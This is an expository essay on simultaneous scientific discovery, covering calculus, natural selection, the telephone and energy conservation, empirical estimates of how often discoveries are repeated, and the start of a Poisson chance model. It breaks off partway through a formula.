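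Newton and Leibniz solved the same problems with different concepts. Newton's method relied on motion and infinite series, while Leibniz's had a notation so convenient that much of the work became mechanical. Mathematicians on the Continent made rapid progress with it while the British kept using Newton's dot notation. Huygens, Wallis, Barrow and Gregory were also strong mathematicians and had most of the same ingredients. Gregory probably came closest, but he died in 1675 at the age of 36.

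### Natural selection

The theory of natural selection has few parts. Organisms vary, and their offspring inherit some of the variation. More organisms are born than can survive. Those with helpful variations tend to leave more offspring, so over many generations the species changes.

Most of this was familiar to naturalists by the 1830s. Thomas Malthus had argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply. Charles Lyell's *Principles of Geology* (1830–33) persuaded many readers that slow causes could reshape the earth over immense periods. Lyell also described and rejected Lamarck's theory that species change, and wrote about the struggle for existence among species. Animal breeders knew that selection could change a breed. Collectors kept finding similar but distinct species on neighbouring islands, which was hard to explain if each species had been created separately. *Vestiges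 of the Natural History of Creation*, an anonymous best-seller of 1844, then made evolution a subject of public argument, though it offered no convincing mechanism.

Soon after returning from the voyage of the *Beagle* in 1836, Darwin became convinced that species change. He read Malthus in the autumn of 1838 and saw how the struggle for food could determine which individuals reproduce, as a breeder does. He wrote a short sketch of the theory in 1842 and an essay of some 230 pages in 1844, which he asked his wife to publish if he died. He then spent eight years classifying barnacles.

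Wallace read *Vestiges* in 1845 and went to the Amazon three years later, partly to look for evidence about the origin of species. In 1855, while collecting in Borneo, he published a paper arguing that each new species appears close in place and time to one it resembles. Early in 1858, ill with fever in the Moluccas, he remembered Malthus, and within days he had written out the theory and sent it to Darwin. Darwin said the essay arrived in June. It upset him, and Merton quotes him apologizing to Lyell for his "trumpery feelings" and complaining a day later about losing "my priority of many years' standing". Lyell and the botanist Joseph Hooker arranged for the Linnean Society in London to hear Wallace's essay and extracts from Darwin's manuscripts together on 1 July. Darwin then finally wrote *On the Origin of Species*, published in November 1859.

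Darwin told Lyell that Wallace could hardly have written a better summary of the 1842 sketch. But Darwin built his case on domestic breeding, while Wallace argued in his essay that we can learn little about wild animals from domestic ones. Darwin wrote mainly about competition between individuals. Some passages in Wallace seem to be about one variety displacing another, and historians disagree over how much this difference matters. Wallace later came to doubt most of Darwin's theory of sexual selection, and from 1869 he held that natural selection could not explain the human mind.

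Wallace is weaker evidence than he first seems for the argument's third step, that the discoverers were competent but not extreme. He left school at about 14, worked as a surveyor, and paid for his travels by selling specimens. But by 1858 he had spent some eight years collecting in the tropics with this problem in mind, which very few people alive had done. The zoologist Thomas Huxley remembered thinking, when he understood Darwin's idea, how stupid he had been not to think of it himself. His reaction suggests that the idea was simple, but it doesn't show that the idea was easy to find, because Huxley was one of the ablest zoologists in Britain and had missed it, as had Lyell.

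### The telephone

Lemley (2011) argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that a dozen or so famous inventions, including the telephone, had several inventors. A telephone needs a transmitter to turn sound into an electric current and a receiver to turn the current back into sound. Hans Christian Ørsted found the link between electricity and magnetism in 1820, William Sturgeon made an electromagnet by 1824, and the electric telegraph was in commercial use by the 1840s. In 1860 a German schoolteacher, Philipp Reis, built a transmitter in which a vibrating membrane opened and closed an electrical contact.

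Reis's device carried the pitch of a sound well but carried speech badly. Its current could only be on or off, and vowels differ from one another in the detailed shape of their sound waves. To transmit speech clearly, the current has to rise and fall with the wave.

Bell and Gray both reached this point through the harmonic telegraph. Telegraph companies in the early 1870s badly wanted to send several messages down one wire. One way was to send each at its own pitch, with tuned reeds at the far end to separate them. A wire that can carry several tones at once is partway to carrying a voice. Bell also came to the idea through Alexander Ellis, who had told him about an apparatus that Hermann von Helmholtz used to produce artificial vowel sounds. Bell later testified that it had moved him to try similar experiments. In June 1875 he heard over the wire a reed that his assistant, Thomas Watson,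 had plucked in another room.

Lemley thinks Bell's real contribution was to vary the strength of the current, and adds that Thomas Edison was experimenting with this too. When Bell and Gray filed their papers in February 1876, Bell had not yet transmitted intelligible speech. Gray's filing was a caveat, a notice that entitled an inventor who was still working on a device to be told of any competing application.

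Gray's caveat described a liquid transmitter, in which a diaphragm moves a wire up and down in slightly acidic water, changing the electrical resistance and so the current. Bell's application relied mainly on a different transmitter, in which the voice moves a piece of iron near an electromagnet, but it also included a passage on varying the resistance with a liquid. The patent examiner, Zenas Wilber, at first suspended the application because it conflicted with Gray's caveat. Bell went to Washington to discuss it, and the patent was issued on 7 March. Three days later Bell spoke his first intelligible words to Watson, through a liquid transmitter very like Gray's. In 1886 Wilber swore that he had shown Bell the caveat, contradicting his own earlier sworn statement. Bell denied having been shown it. Historians still disagree about whether Bell copied the liquid transmitter. He seems to have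 designed the electromagnetic one himself, and his company's first telephones used that principle.

The United States Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent in 1888, in a case that fills a whole volume of its reports. The patent covered any device that sent sound using a current shaped like the sound wave, so Bell's rivals could not avoid infringing it by building a different transmitter. Three of the seven justices dissented because they believed Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic, had made a telephone before Bell did.

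The telephone fits the third step of the argument best of the four cases. Bell was a teacher of the deaf who understood speech unusually well but knew rather little about electricity. Gray was a professional inventor whose firm had become Western Electric, and Lemley says that his receiver worked better than Bell's. Hounshell has suggested that Gray's expertise held him back, because the telegraph men whose opinion he respected regarded the telephone as a toy. Both inventors were talented, but neither needs to have been a genius of Newton's rank.

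### Energy conservation

Kuhn studied in detail the discovery that energy changes form while its total stays the same. In *Employment Before Formulation*, Katzir (2019) describes Kuhn's 1959 paper and how later historians responded to it. Kuhn found twelve people who had each grasped what he considered essential parts of the idea by about 1850. He called them pioneers rather than discoverers because their ideas differed so much.

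Four of the twelve (Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Helmholtz) combined a general principle with definite quantities. Another four (Sadi Carnot, Marc Séguin, Karl Holtzmann and Gustave-Adolphe Hirn) worked out only that heat and mechanical work can be converted into each other at a fixed rate. Karl Friedrich Mohr, William Grove, Michael Faraday and Justus Liebig saw the forces of nature as connected but had no quantitative concept of energy.

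Part of the idea dated from 1788, when Joseph-Louis Lagrange derived a conservation law for mechanical systems without friction. In modern terms, half the mass times the square of the velocity, plus a quantity that depends on position, stays constant. The law did not cover heat, electricity or chemistry, and over the next fifty years experimenters kept finding connections among these, which Bowler and Morus (2020) describe in *The Conservation of Energy*. Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 seemed to turn chemical action into electricity. After Ørsted's discovery in 1820, Faraday made a wire carrying a current rotate around a magnet, and about a decade later he produced a current by moving a magnet. Thomas Seebeck obtained electricity from heat. Carnot analysed the steam engine in 1824, but believed heat passed through it undiminished, as water passes through a mill.

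Kuhn attributed the cluster of discoveries to three factors: the growing number of known conversion processes like these, the interest in engines and how much work they could deliver, and *Naturphilosophie*. In this German Romantic philosophy, all natural forces were forms of one underlying force.

The four leading pioneers took quite different paths. Mayer, a ship's doctor, was bleeding sailors in the East Indies when he noticed that their venous blood was unusually bright red. According to Skulls in the Stars' *John Tyndall rescues Julius Mayer, 1862* (2023), he concluded that their bodies were using less oxygen because the climate helped keep them warm, and this set him thinking about causes and their effects. He published his first paper on the subject in 1842. A grant abstract on Grantome notes that other people had made similar observations of blood without arriving at any such theory.

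Joule, the son of a Manchester brewer, began by building electric motors. He wanted to know how much work they did per pound of zinc their batteries consumed, as an engineer would ask how much work an engine did per pound of coal. By 1845 he was using falling weights to turn a paddle in a container of water and measuring how much the water warmed. He calculated that heating a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit took as much work as lifting 890 pounds by one foot. The modern figure is about 778, so his was about 14% too high. The experiment required extremely precise temperature measurements, and the brewery had given him both the equipment and the skill to make them.

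Colding, a Danish engineering student, believed that the forces of nature expressed the essence of God and so could not perish. In 1840 he took this idea to his teacher, Ørsted, who advised him to do some experiments first (Kragh 2009, *Conservation and controversy*). Colding measured the heat produced by friction and reported in 1843 that it was proportional to the work done. Helmholtz, then a young physician, published the most mathematical treatment in 1847. He showed that conservation follows either if all natural forces act along the lines between particles or if nobody can get work out of nothing.

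Later historians have rejected much of Kuhn's explanation but kept most of his list of discoverers. Peter Heimann showed that physicists already knew of many conversion processes in the late eighteenth century, so the new ones may not explain the timing of the discovery. Kenneth Caneva found that *Naturphilosophie* had little to do with Mayer, Liebig or Colding, and Kragh agrees about Mayer and Colding. Kuhn's appeal to engines has held up better, though engines mattered to Joule and apparently not to Helmholtz. So even for a discovery with a dozen candidate discoverers and more than a century of scholarship, nobody can say with much confidence which earlier results made it possible.

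### Whether they found the same thing

A multiple discovery has to be one discovery made several times. Yehuda Elkana argued in 1970 that energy conservation doesn't qualify because its supposed discoverers were answering different questions. By his account, a group in England cared about how efficiently one kind of power could be turned into another and established that heat is a form of motion. A mostly German group cared about the source of animal heat and conservation as a philosophical principle. Crosbie Smith went further and treated energy conservation as a cultural construction that physicists in northern Britain built up and promoted, rather than a truth they discovered.

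In 1856 Colding told the Royal Danish Academy that thinking uses up the forces of nature. He believed that the total of all forces stayed constant, but that the share physicists could measure must be shrinking because intellectual life was growing. No physicist today would call that the conservation of energy. Kragh says that even Mayer and Joule can be seen to have discovered the same thing only in hindsight. William Thomson and W. J. Macquorn Rankine gave the word "energy" its modern scientific meaning only between 1849 and 1855, according to *Scientific and Technical Understanding of Energy*.

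The economist Don Patinkin proposed a stricter test in a 1983 article, *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message*, which examined claims that Michał Kalecki and a group of Swedish economists had anticipated John Maynard Keynes's theory of employment. He argued that people should get credit for a discovery only if it was the main thing they were trying to say. A passing remark does not count, even if later readers find the whole theory in it. His test would exclude Patrick Matthew, who described natural selection in 1831 in an appendix to a book on growing timber for warships.

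The sociologist Augustine Brannigan argued in *The Social Basis of Scientific Discoveries* (1981) that "discovery" is a status a community grants afterwards. In his best-known example, three botanists who published on heredity in 1900 are usually said to have rediscovered Gregor Mendel's laws of 1865. Brannigan thought Mendel had been studying a different question, whether hybrids could form new species, and that biologists reinterpreted his paper partly to settle who had priority in 1900. If so, some multiple discoveries result from how scientists tell the history of their field.

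Merton answered objections of this kind by arguing that discoveries need not be identical, only functionally equivalent, meaning that they do the same job for later science. Newton's fluxions and Leibniz's differentials pass this test easily, since a mathematician could solve the same problems with either. The citation study *Is Science Inevitable?* uses a version of the test that a computer can apply, counting papers as a multiple when they independently displace the same earlier reference. This allows a search of millions of papers, but two papers can displace the same reference for different reasons.

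Merton's standard seems reasonable for deciding whether science would have carried on much the same without a particular person. It works less well as evidence about difficulty, because a looser description of the discovery gives it more discoverers and makes the step look easier. If the discovery is that heat and work exchange at a fixed rate, eight of Kuhn's twelve made it. If it is a general and quantitative principle covering all the forces of nature, four did, or three if Caneva is right that Colding had no concept of energy. If it is a mathematical formulation for the whole of physics, Helmholtz may be the only one. Anyone who uses multiples to argue about difficulty should choose one description first and apply it to every candidate.

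### Whether they found it independently

Discoverers can depend on one another in several ways, and copying is the most obvious. Newton's supporters accused Leibniz of copying the calculus. A committee of the Royal Society found in Newton's favour in 1712, but Newton was the society's president and wrote much of the report. Leibniz did have the opportunity to copy, because he took notes from Newton's unpublished 1669 paper on a visit to London in October 1676. But the notes concern infinite series, and his own manuscripts show that he had introduced ∫ and *d* a year earlier. Historians now generally accept that he worked independently.

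John Langdon Brooks has made a similar accusation against Darwin, arguing that Wallace's essay arrived earlier than Darwin admitted and that Darwin borrowed from it. But Darwin did not need Wallace's essay for the central idea, whenever it arrived. His own essay of 1844 already contained natural selection, and in September 1857 he had sent the American botanist Asa Gray an outline of his theory, including his account of how species diverge.

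People can also copy without knowing it, through what Merton calls cryptomnesia, in which someone mistakes a forgotten memory for a new idea. The statistician W. Allen Wallis thought he had invented numbering tables by the page they appear on, then learned that a 1932 handbook had done it. He was almost certain he owned the handbook, and although he couldn't remember opening it, he couldn't rule it out. So even an honest discoverer's word can't prove independence, and for most multiples there is little other evidence. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples and found fierce priority disputes in 92% of those from before 1700, but in only 33% of those from the first half of the twentieth century. Merton suggested that scientists were learning to expect rivals. These figures don't measure whether the later discoveries were any more independent.

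A milder form of dependence is learning that a solution exists. In 1609 Galileo heard that someone in the Netherlands had made a device for seeing distant things, and he soon built a telescope. He had to work out the lenses, but he already knew that lenses would solve the problem. Such news turns an open question into something like one of Kuhn's puzzles, and it seldom appears in historical records. In letters of 1676, Newton told Leibniz that he had a general method, but he scrambled the key sentence into an anagram. Leibniz already had his own method by then, but if the letters had come two years earlier, it would be much harder to say how much he had done alone.

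Finally, discoverers may draw on the same sources. Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) points out that researchers who work independently of each other can still share the beliefs of their field. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus and Lyell. Brooke adds that both came from an island "riven with industrial competition", which may have made a theory about struggle easier to think of. The Measure for Measure essay concludes that agreement between such people is weak evidence that science had to take the path it did, since others might have started from different assumptions and done as well.

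The energy case has become weaker on this test. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a meeting of historians of science in Edinburgh in July 2026, expands Kuhn's twelve pioneers to twenty and reports that nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 were much better known than historians had thought. Liebig's confused writing about a vital force that seemed to do work in living things also prompted two of the leading four, Mayer and Helmholtz, to ask where an animal's heat and motion come from. Colding may be the best case for independence, since he knew nothing of Mayer or Joule in 1843. But his paper wasn't published until 1856, and then only in Danish.

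These kinds of dependence weaken the argument to different degrees. If one discoverer copied another, the discovery was made only once and can't support the argument. If the second discoverer knew that a solution existed, the second discovery is a poor guide to how hard the first one was. Common sources barely weaken the second step, that a discovery comes within reach of several people *because* they share the same earlier work. But two discoverers who shared sources provide less evidence than two separate trials would. If Liebig's confusion prompted both Mayer and Helmholtz, their success shows what able people could do with that prompt, and much less about what would have happened without it.

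### How large the last step was

Earlier work had brought each of these discoveries much closer than popular accounts suggest. Gregory and Barrow had already proved the key relation in calculus, and naturalists had every component of natural selection. Katzir shows that from the late 1810s physicists such as Augustin Fresnel and André-Marie Ampère were obtaining new results by assuming that nobody can get power from nothing, well before anyone had stated the general law of energy conservation. Lemley explains the timing by noting that a flash of genius could come at any date, whereas a step in a process usually follows the step before it.

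A discovery can be hard to make even when it is only a small step from what is already known. Francis Galton, a pioneer of the statistical study of talent, wrote in *English Men of Science* that few discoveries are wholly due to one man. He thought that vague ideas circulate in conversation and literature until someone more perceptive and quicker than the rest sees them clearly. In his account, most people who have heard the ideas do not see them clearly, and the four cases support this.

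If a hundred people in Europe could follow Wallis and Barrow in the 1660s and 1670s (the true figure is unknown), the two who produced calculus were one in fifty of that group, which is a little under 6 bits of selection. Europe then had roughly 100 million inhabitants, so the same two people were one in 50 million of the whole population, or nearly 26 bits. The difference, about 20 bits, is the rarity of being among the hundred. Much of that was a matter of education, leisure and sex, but some of it must have been talent, since most educated men with free time could not follow Wallis either.

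The low figure doesn't make Newton or Leibniz ordinary. Newton went on to write the *Principia*. Leibniz went from near ignorance of advanced mathematics to the calculus in about three years, and he also did original work in logic, philosophy and the design of calculating machines. Darwin was slower, but few naturalists have matched his range or patience, and he spent twenty years looking for objections to his own theory. If the third step of the argument means that the discoverers were no better than a typical competent specialist, Newton, Leibniz and Darwin are counterexamples. Bell, Gray, Colding and perhaps Mayer support it better. Mayer's first attempt at a paper, in 1841, contained elementary mistakes in mechanics, and the journal never printed it.

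The multiples are better evidence that several people could reach the idea than that several people could have turned it into working science. Matthew published natural selection 28 years before the *Origin* and convinced almost nobody, because he offered a few pages of assertion where Darwin later offered a book full of evidence. Mayer stated the equivalence of heat and work before Joule's paddle wheel experiment, but Joule's measurements and Helmholtz's mathematics gave physicists something they could check and use. For a related reason, Merton objected to calling the extra discoverers in a multiple superfluous, since a discovery often goes unnoticed the first time and somebody has to make it again.

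## How often discoveries are made more than once

The calculus, natural selection, the telephone and the conservation of energy are well-known examples partly because several people came up with each, so they can't show how often that happens. To test the argument's second step, that discoveries come within reach of several people, we need to know what share of all discoveries, or of all important ones, more than one person made. Estimates range from about 0.02% to 55%, mainly because researchers have looked at very different discoveries and disagreed about what counts as a repeat.

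### The catalogues

The oldest evidence is a series of lists. Ogburn and Thomas found their 148 cases, according to *Progression of the Inevitable*, by combing scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries between 1420 and 1901. Heleo repeats their remark that more research would lengthen the list considerably, and later collectors did find more. Merton's 264 cases date from 1600 to 1950. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton assembled 1,434 multiples from between 1350 and 1990, which took a decade of manual searching, according to *Is Science Inevitable?*

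Even the longest list probably misses many multiples. A 1978 analysis of the two earlier lists, summarized in Simonton's *Select Publication Abstracts*, concluded that they may greatly undercount multiples, particularly those with only a few discoverers. A discovery with two claimants is easier to miss than one with five, especially if the second claimant publishes as late and as obscurely as Colding did.

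The lists also contain doubtful cases. Ogburn and Thomas included the steamboat because different people gave sole credit for it to Fulton, Jouffroy, Rumsey, Stevens or Symmington. But these men built different boats over roughly a quarter of a century, and the later ones could have learned from the earlier. Michaël Bikard, a researcher at the business school INSEAD, recalls in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* that critics attacked the 1922 list for being vague about what makes two discoveries the same.

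Even a complete list of multiple discoveries wouldn't show how common they are, because it would leave out the discoveries made only once. Merton wrote that the history of science records thousands of cases in which people independently made the same discovery. Thousands would be a large share of history's great discoveries, but a negligible share of the 29 million papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research.

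The lists settle little about how common multiples are. For a 1975 study of how scientific fields rise and fall together, Simonton tabulated 12,761 major contributions made between 800 BC and 1900. Ogburn and Thomas's list would imply that about 1% of these were multiples, and Simonton's own list about 11%. Neither figure is a real estimate, because the lists cover different periods and nobody has checked how many of the multiples are among the 12,761.

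The lists' sources create another bias, because people write biographies of successful scientists and keep their letters. If one obscure chemist repeated another's work in 1850, probably no biographer mentioned it. Any rate drawn from the lists would therefore apply only to prominent discoveries.

### Counting the discoveries made once

Several researchers have avoided these problems by starting with a whole population of projects or discoveries and looking for repeats. Clancy reviews their work in *How common is independent discovery?*

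In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether a rival had ever published their result first. Some 63% said this had happened at least once, and 16% said more than once. For their current project, 1.2% said it had already happened. Clancy assumes that these scientists were on average halfway through their projects, and so doubles the figure to about 2.5% per project.

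The career figure and the project figure are more compatible than they look. A scientist who completes forty projects, each with a 2.5% chance of being beaten, has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once. So most scientists can be beaten at some point in their careers even though very few projects are. The survey relied on scientists to judge whether a competitor's result was the same as theirs, and they could not report competitors they had never heard of.

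The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a field with much better records. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, often by studying how crystals of them scatter X-rays. Before publishing, a team normally deposits its model in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps the model confidential until the paper appears. The deposits show what each team had finished, including teams that then learned they had lost a race. Hill and Stein found that, from 1999 to 2017, the structures of 2.9% of proteins were discovered independently by more than one team.

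This is probably the most reliable of the rates, because the data bank is close to a census of the field. But it is weak evidence of how hard the discoveries were. Finding a protein's shape is a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, and many laboratories could presumably have solved structures that only one did. They had good reason not to try, because most of the credit goes to whoever finishes first, so it makes sense to check for rivals before starting. Merton called routine problems "the small change of science" and thought they were bound to be solved once somebody worked on them seriously. A low rate of multiples can therefore result from researchers dividing up the work, so it doesn't show that the discoverers were hard to replace.

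Deryc Painter and colleagues studied a different kind of step, the borrowing of concepts. They looked at evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary biology to health and disease. They listed the technical terms in the field's papers from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new terms in papers from 2007 to 2011. A new term usually meant that someone had borrowed an idea from another field. Of the 3,488 new terms that appeared again in a later year, 197 (5.6%) had entered the field through more than one paper in the same year. That figure probably overestimates how often people borrowed the same idea independently, because the same author might have written both papers. Clancy thinks 2 to 3% is more plausible.

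Importing a concept from a neighbouring field is among the smallest steps in science, yet at least 94% of these terms were introduced by only one paper in their first year. The one-year limit explains some of this, since a paper published in December and another in January would not count as a match. Still, it seems that several people do not always take the same small step at once.

### Searching citations for twins

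When two teams make the same discovery, later authors tend to credit both by citing their papers together in the same brackets. Bikard wrote a program to find pairs of papers regularly cited this way and identified 10,927 in PubMed. INSEAD Knowledge lists four measures of how alike the papers in a pair are: how often scientists cite them together, how similar their wording is, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back. Other researchers can use these measures to choose how alike two papers must be to count as the same discovery.

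Dividing the 10,927 pairs by the 29.3 million papers in PubMed gives a rate of less than 0.04%, which is probably too low because the program could find a pair only if each paper had at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both was available. Clancy could not tell how many papers qualify. If one in ten does, the rate is about 0.4%, and if one in a hundred does, it is nearly 4%. The method also misses any discoverer whom the field has ignored.

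Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, took a broader view of the citation network by giving each paper two vectors, lists of numbers that locate it among other papers. One vector reflects the earlier work that the paper builds on, and the other the later work that builds on it. A program learned the vectors by following chains of citations at random and predicting which papers would come next. If two papers report the same discovery, later scientists should use them in much the same way, so their vectors for later work should be close together.

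Kim and colleagues applied this to 332,518 papers from the journals of the American Physical Society and found 18,417 pairs of close neighbours published in the same year. They could not check so many by hand, so they read the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. In 34 of these, the authors acknowledged that somebody else had independently made the same discovery. Another 30 each reported part of a discovery that one team had split across several papers, and the remaining 16 did not report simultaneous discoveries.

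The 34 papers don't give a rate for physics, because Kim and colleagues had already selected the pairs most likely to be twins. The 30 same-team papers may be more useful. They had no second discoverer but make up nearly half of the papers that shared a discovery with another paper, so an automated count that ignores authorship could be almost twice as high as it should be.

Kim and colleagues also found a flaw in the disruption index, which *Is Science Inevitable?* used to select its breakthroughs. A paper scores high on the index when later papers cite it without also citing its sources, which suggests that it replaced them. The score can be misleadingly low when two papers report the same discovery and cite each other, because each then counts as a source of the other. In November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, now called the J/ψ meson,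 and each team cited the other. Later physicists usually cited both papers, which lowered both scores. One of the two papers ranked near the very bottom for disruption, but would have ranked in the top 1% without the mutual citation.

*Is Science Inevitable?* considered only papers that scored above 0.2 on this index, so it may have excluded some of the clearest multiples in modern science. It may also include cases that don't belong. It describes Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as having proposed the double helix independently in 1953, but James Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's work before he and Francis Crick built their model. Because the study may both miss real multiples and count false ones, its large sample isn't enough to establish how common multiples are among breakthroughs.

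### Collisions at the patent office

Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else applied first. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office opened a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Assuming a decision takes about two years, Clancy compares them with the 6.3 million successful applications filed between 1996 and 2012. Even if every decision involved two people inventing the same thing independently, this happened in only about 0.02% of applications, or roughly one in 4,700.

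An interference is declared only when both inventors apply, their claims overlap, and an examiner notices. An inventor who learns that a rival has already filed has little reason to pay for an application. Bikard adds that journals can let two teams share the credit for a discovery, while the patent system gives the whole reward to one.

A looser test produces a far higher figure. Christopher Cotropia and David Schwartz examined 1.4 million United States patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Examiners later cited about 14% of them when rejecting other people's applications as not new. Many of those applications overlapped only partly with the earlier patent, and some applicants may have been adapting an invention they already knew about. Clancy's rough correction for partial overlap lowers the figure to at most 8% over a decade. Estimates from patent records therefore range from 0.02% to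 several hundred times that, depending on how much overlap researchers require and how long they wait for it.

### Historic inventions

All these studies include a lot of minor work. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), Brian Potter, who writes about the history of technology, looked only at major inventions. Potter took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which is limited to those with a profound, global and lasting effect, and searched the historical literature on each for signs of other inventors.

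The weakest of the three kinds of evidence Potter accepted is a description of the same basic idea. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent in 1926 on an idea similar to the transistor, which came to light when Bell Labs prepared to patent its own device in 1948. Computer History Museum's *1926* describes Lilienfeld's design as a three-electrode amplifier that used copper sulfide as a semiconductor. Engineers would now call it a field-effect transistor. Lilienfeld probably never built one, and it almost certainly wouldn't have worked with the materials of the time. Potter counts it anyway, because the patent described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, but would not count a mere wish for a solid-state amplifier.

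A serious attempt to build the invention is stronger evidence, even if it failed. Several people tried to make ammonia from its elements using high pressure and metal catalysts, but only Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded. The strongest evidence is a second success or near-success. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each built a jet engine, and the engines first ran within about a year of each other. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

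Of the 190 or so inventions, 105 (about 55%) had at least one of these kinds of multiple effort. In 72 cases (about 38%), there were several successes or near-successes. In the other 33, the only parallel efforts were descriptions or failed attempts. Potter found no clear change in the overall rate between 1800 and 1970, though multiple successes may have become less common in the twentieth century. The rates were also similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions.

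The 38% figure is better for the argument about ordinary steps. Lilienfeld's patent shows that the idea of a transistor was available more than twenty years before anyone had a working one. It doesn't show that another team could have built one in 1948, and most of the difficulty may have been in building it.

Some of Potter's classifications were hard to make. Gray's work on the telephone could count as either a serious effort or a mere description. Vasily Petrov discovered the electric arc before Humphry Davy but apparently didn't try to make a lamp from it.

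Independence was even harder to judge. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanize rubber, but Hancock seems to have started only after studying a sample of Goodyear's. Nicolas Appert and Peter Durand are both credited with preserving food in sealed containers, but Durand apparently just patented Appert's process in England. Potter tried to exclude copies like these. Other cases are unclear. Werner von Siemens had access to a publication about Fyodor Pirotsky's electric tram, but nobody seems to know whether it influenced him. Potter generally accepted historians' judgments that two efforts were independent, and did not rule out inventors simply because they might have known that others were trying. These choices are reasonable for a survey of 190 inventions, but they probably raise the rate of multiple discovery it found.

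| Study | Treated as a repeat | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Current projects that a rival had anticipated, doubled to cover the whole project | Projects of 1,947 academics, 1966 | about 2.5% |
| Hill and Stein | Proteins that more than one team solved | Proteins in the Protein Data Bank, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Painter and colleagues | New terms that several papers introduced in one year | 3,488 new terms, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, or perhaps 2–3% |
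| Bikard | Pairs of papers that scientists cite together | 29.3 million papers | under 0.04%, probably far too low |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Interference decisions | 6.3 million patent applications, 1996–2012 | about 0.02% |
| Potter, narrow count | Several successes or near-successes | about 190 historic inventions, 1800–1970 | 38% |
| Potter, broad count | Any multiple description, effort or success | the same inventions | 55% |

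### Why important discoveries repeat more often

Multiple-discovery rates of about 3% for protein structures and 38% for historic inventions could both be correct. They most likely differ because important problems attract more people.

Hill and Stein have the best evidence for this. In a companion study they predicted how many citations a paper on each protein would receive, using only what scientists could have known before they began, such as how many earlier papers discussed the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predicted citations drew more teams. The most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

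Papers on proteins that several teams solved also received more actual citations, about 26 over the next five years, compared with 17 for papers on proteins that one team solved. This comparison is weaker evidence than the predictions, because two papers on the same protein may draw attention to each other, while the predictions are based only on information from before the work started.

Other fields show a similar pattern. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists whose work received more citations were more likely to say that somebody had anticipated them, after allowing for how many papers they had published. Cotropia and Schwartz found that examiners were more likely to cite valuable patents against later applicants, measuring value by citations, lawsuits and whether the owner paid to renew the patent. Clancy is cautious about the patent result because people also have more reason to imitate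 a valuable patent.

By a rough calculation, attention could account for the whole gap. Suppose an average discovery has a 2.9% chance of a successful rival. If 16 times as many rivals try, each with the same independent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.971¹⁶, or about 38%. Sixteen times the usual attention is well within the range that Hill and Stein observed among proteins. This doesn't prove that attention is the explanation, but it shows that historic inventions need not have been easier than ordinary ones to have been repeated so much more often.

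People can only focus on problems that look important in advance. Clancy worries that few people would have been looking for ideas that turned out to matter unexpectedly. Potter is less concerned, because the rate of multiple discovery was high even though the list of historic inventions includes some, such as electrical induction, whose value became clear only later. But Potter admits that this evidence is weak until someone separates the inventions people were hoping for from the surprises, which would be very difficult.

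Historians also look harder at famous inventions. The dispute over the telephone cost millions of dollars, and Bell's opponents had a strong incentive to find an earlier inventor, even an obscure mechanic in Pennsylvania. Nobody would have paid for a similar search over an unprofitable invention such as a door hinge. Potter would like to know how often less prominent inventions were made more than once, but doubts that anyone could measure this because people mostly don't write about them.

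Differences in definition probably widen the gap further. Potter treated something as broad as the light bulb as one invention, while a patent claim may cover one way of making a filament. Potter also allowed decades between efforts, so Lilienfeld's 1926 patent counts as a match for a 1948 device. Painter and colleagues required a match within one calendar year. Nobody has applied a single definition and time limit to both famous and minor discoveries, so it isn't possible to say how much of the gap each cause explains.

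Potter concludes that the ideas behind inventions are often "obvious" in some sense. Once people understood electricity, many of them thought of using it to send signals or make light, and inventors with the same materials tended to converge on similar designs. For important inventions, this supports the second step of the argument fairly well. It supports the third step, that the discoverers were not extreme, much less because, as Merton pointed out, failures usually go uncounted. If one specialist in eight can solve a problem and ten specialists try, there is about a 36% chance that two or more will succeed. The chance is about the same if only one in a thousand can solve it and 1,250 try. Success takes 3 bits of selection in the first case and about 10 in the second.

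Potter's research occasionally gives the missing number of attempts. Cyrus McCormick first operated a mechanical reaper in 1831. In the preceding 45 years, inventors in England and Scotland had made more than thirty attempts at such a machine, including a notable one by Patrick Bell. Success took about 5 bits of selection among people who were already trying if only Bell's machine worked, and less than 2 bits if ten of the machines did.

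## What chance models infer from the counts

Records like the reaper's, which preserve both failures and successes, are rare. Several researchers have tried to estimate the missing numbers from the successes alone. They treat discovery as a kind of lottery and use the proportions of small and large multiples to estimate how many possible discoveries nobody made.

### Searchers and apples

Suppose *N* people are looking for the same discovery, and each has a small chance *p* of making it, independently of the others. On average *Np* of them will succeed. Call this mean *m*. The chance that everybody fails is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which is very close to e⁻ᵐ when *N* is large and *p* is small. The chance that exactly one person succeeds is *m* times as big. The chance of two discoverers is *m*/2 times the chance of one, the chance of three is *m*/3 times the chance of two, and so on. In general,

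chance of exactly *k* discoverers = e⁻ᵐ *m*ᵏ / *k*!

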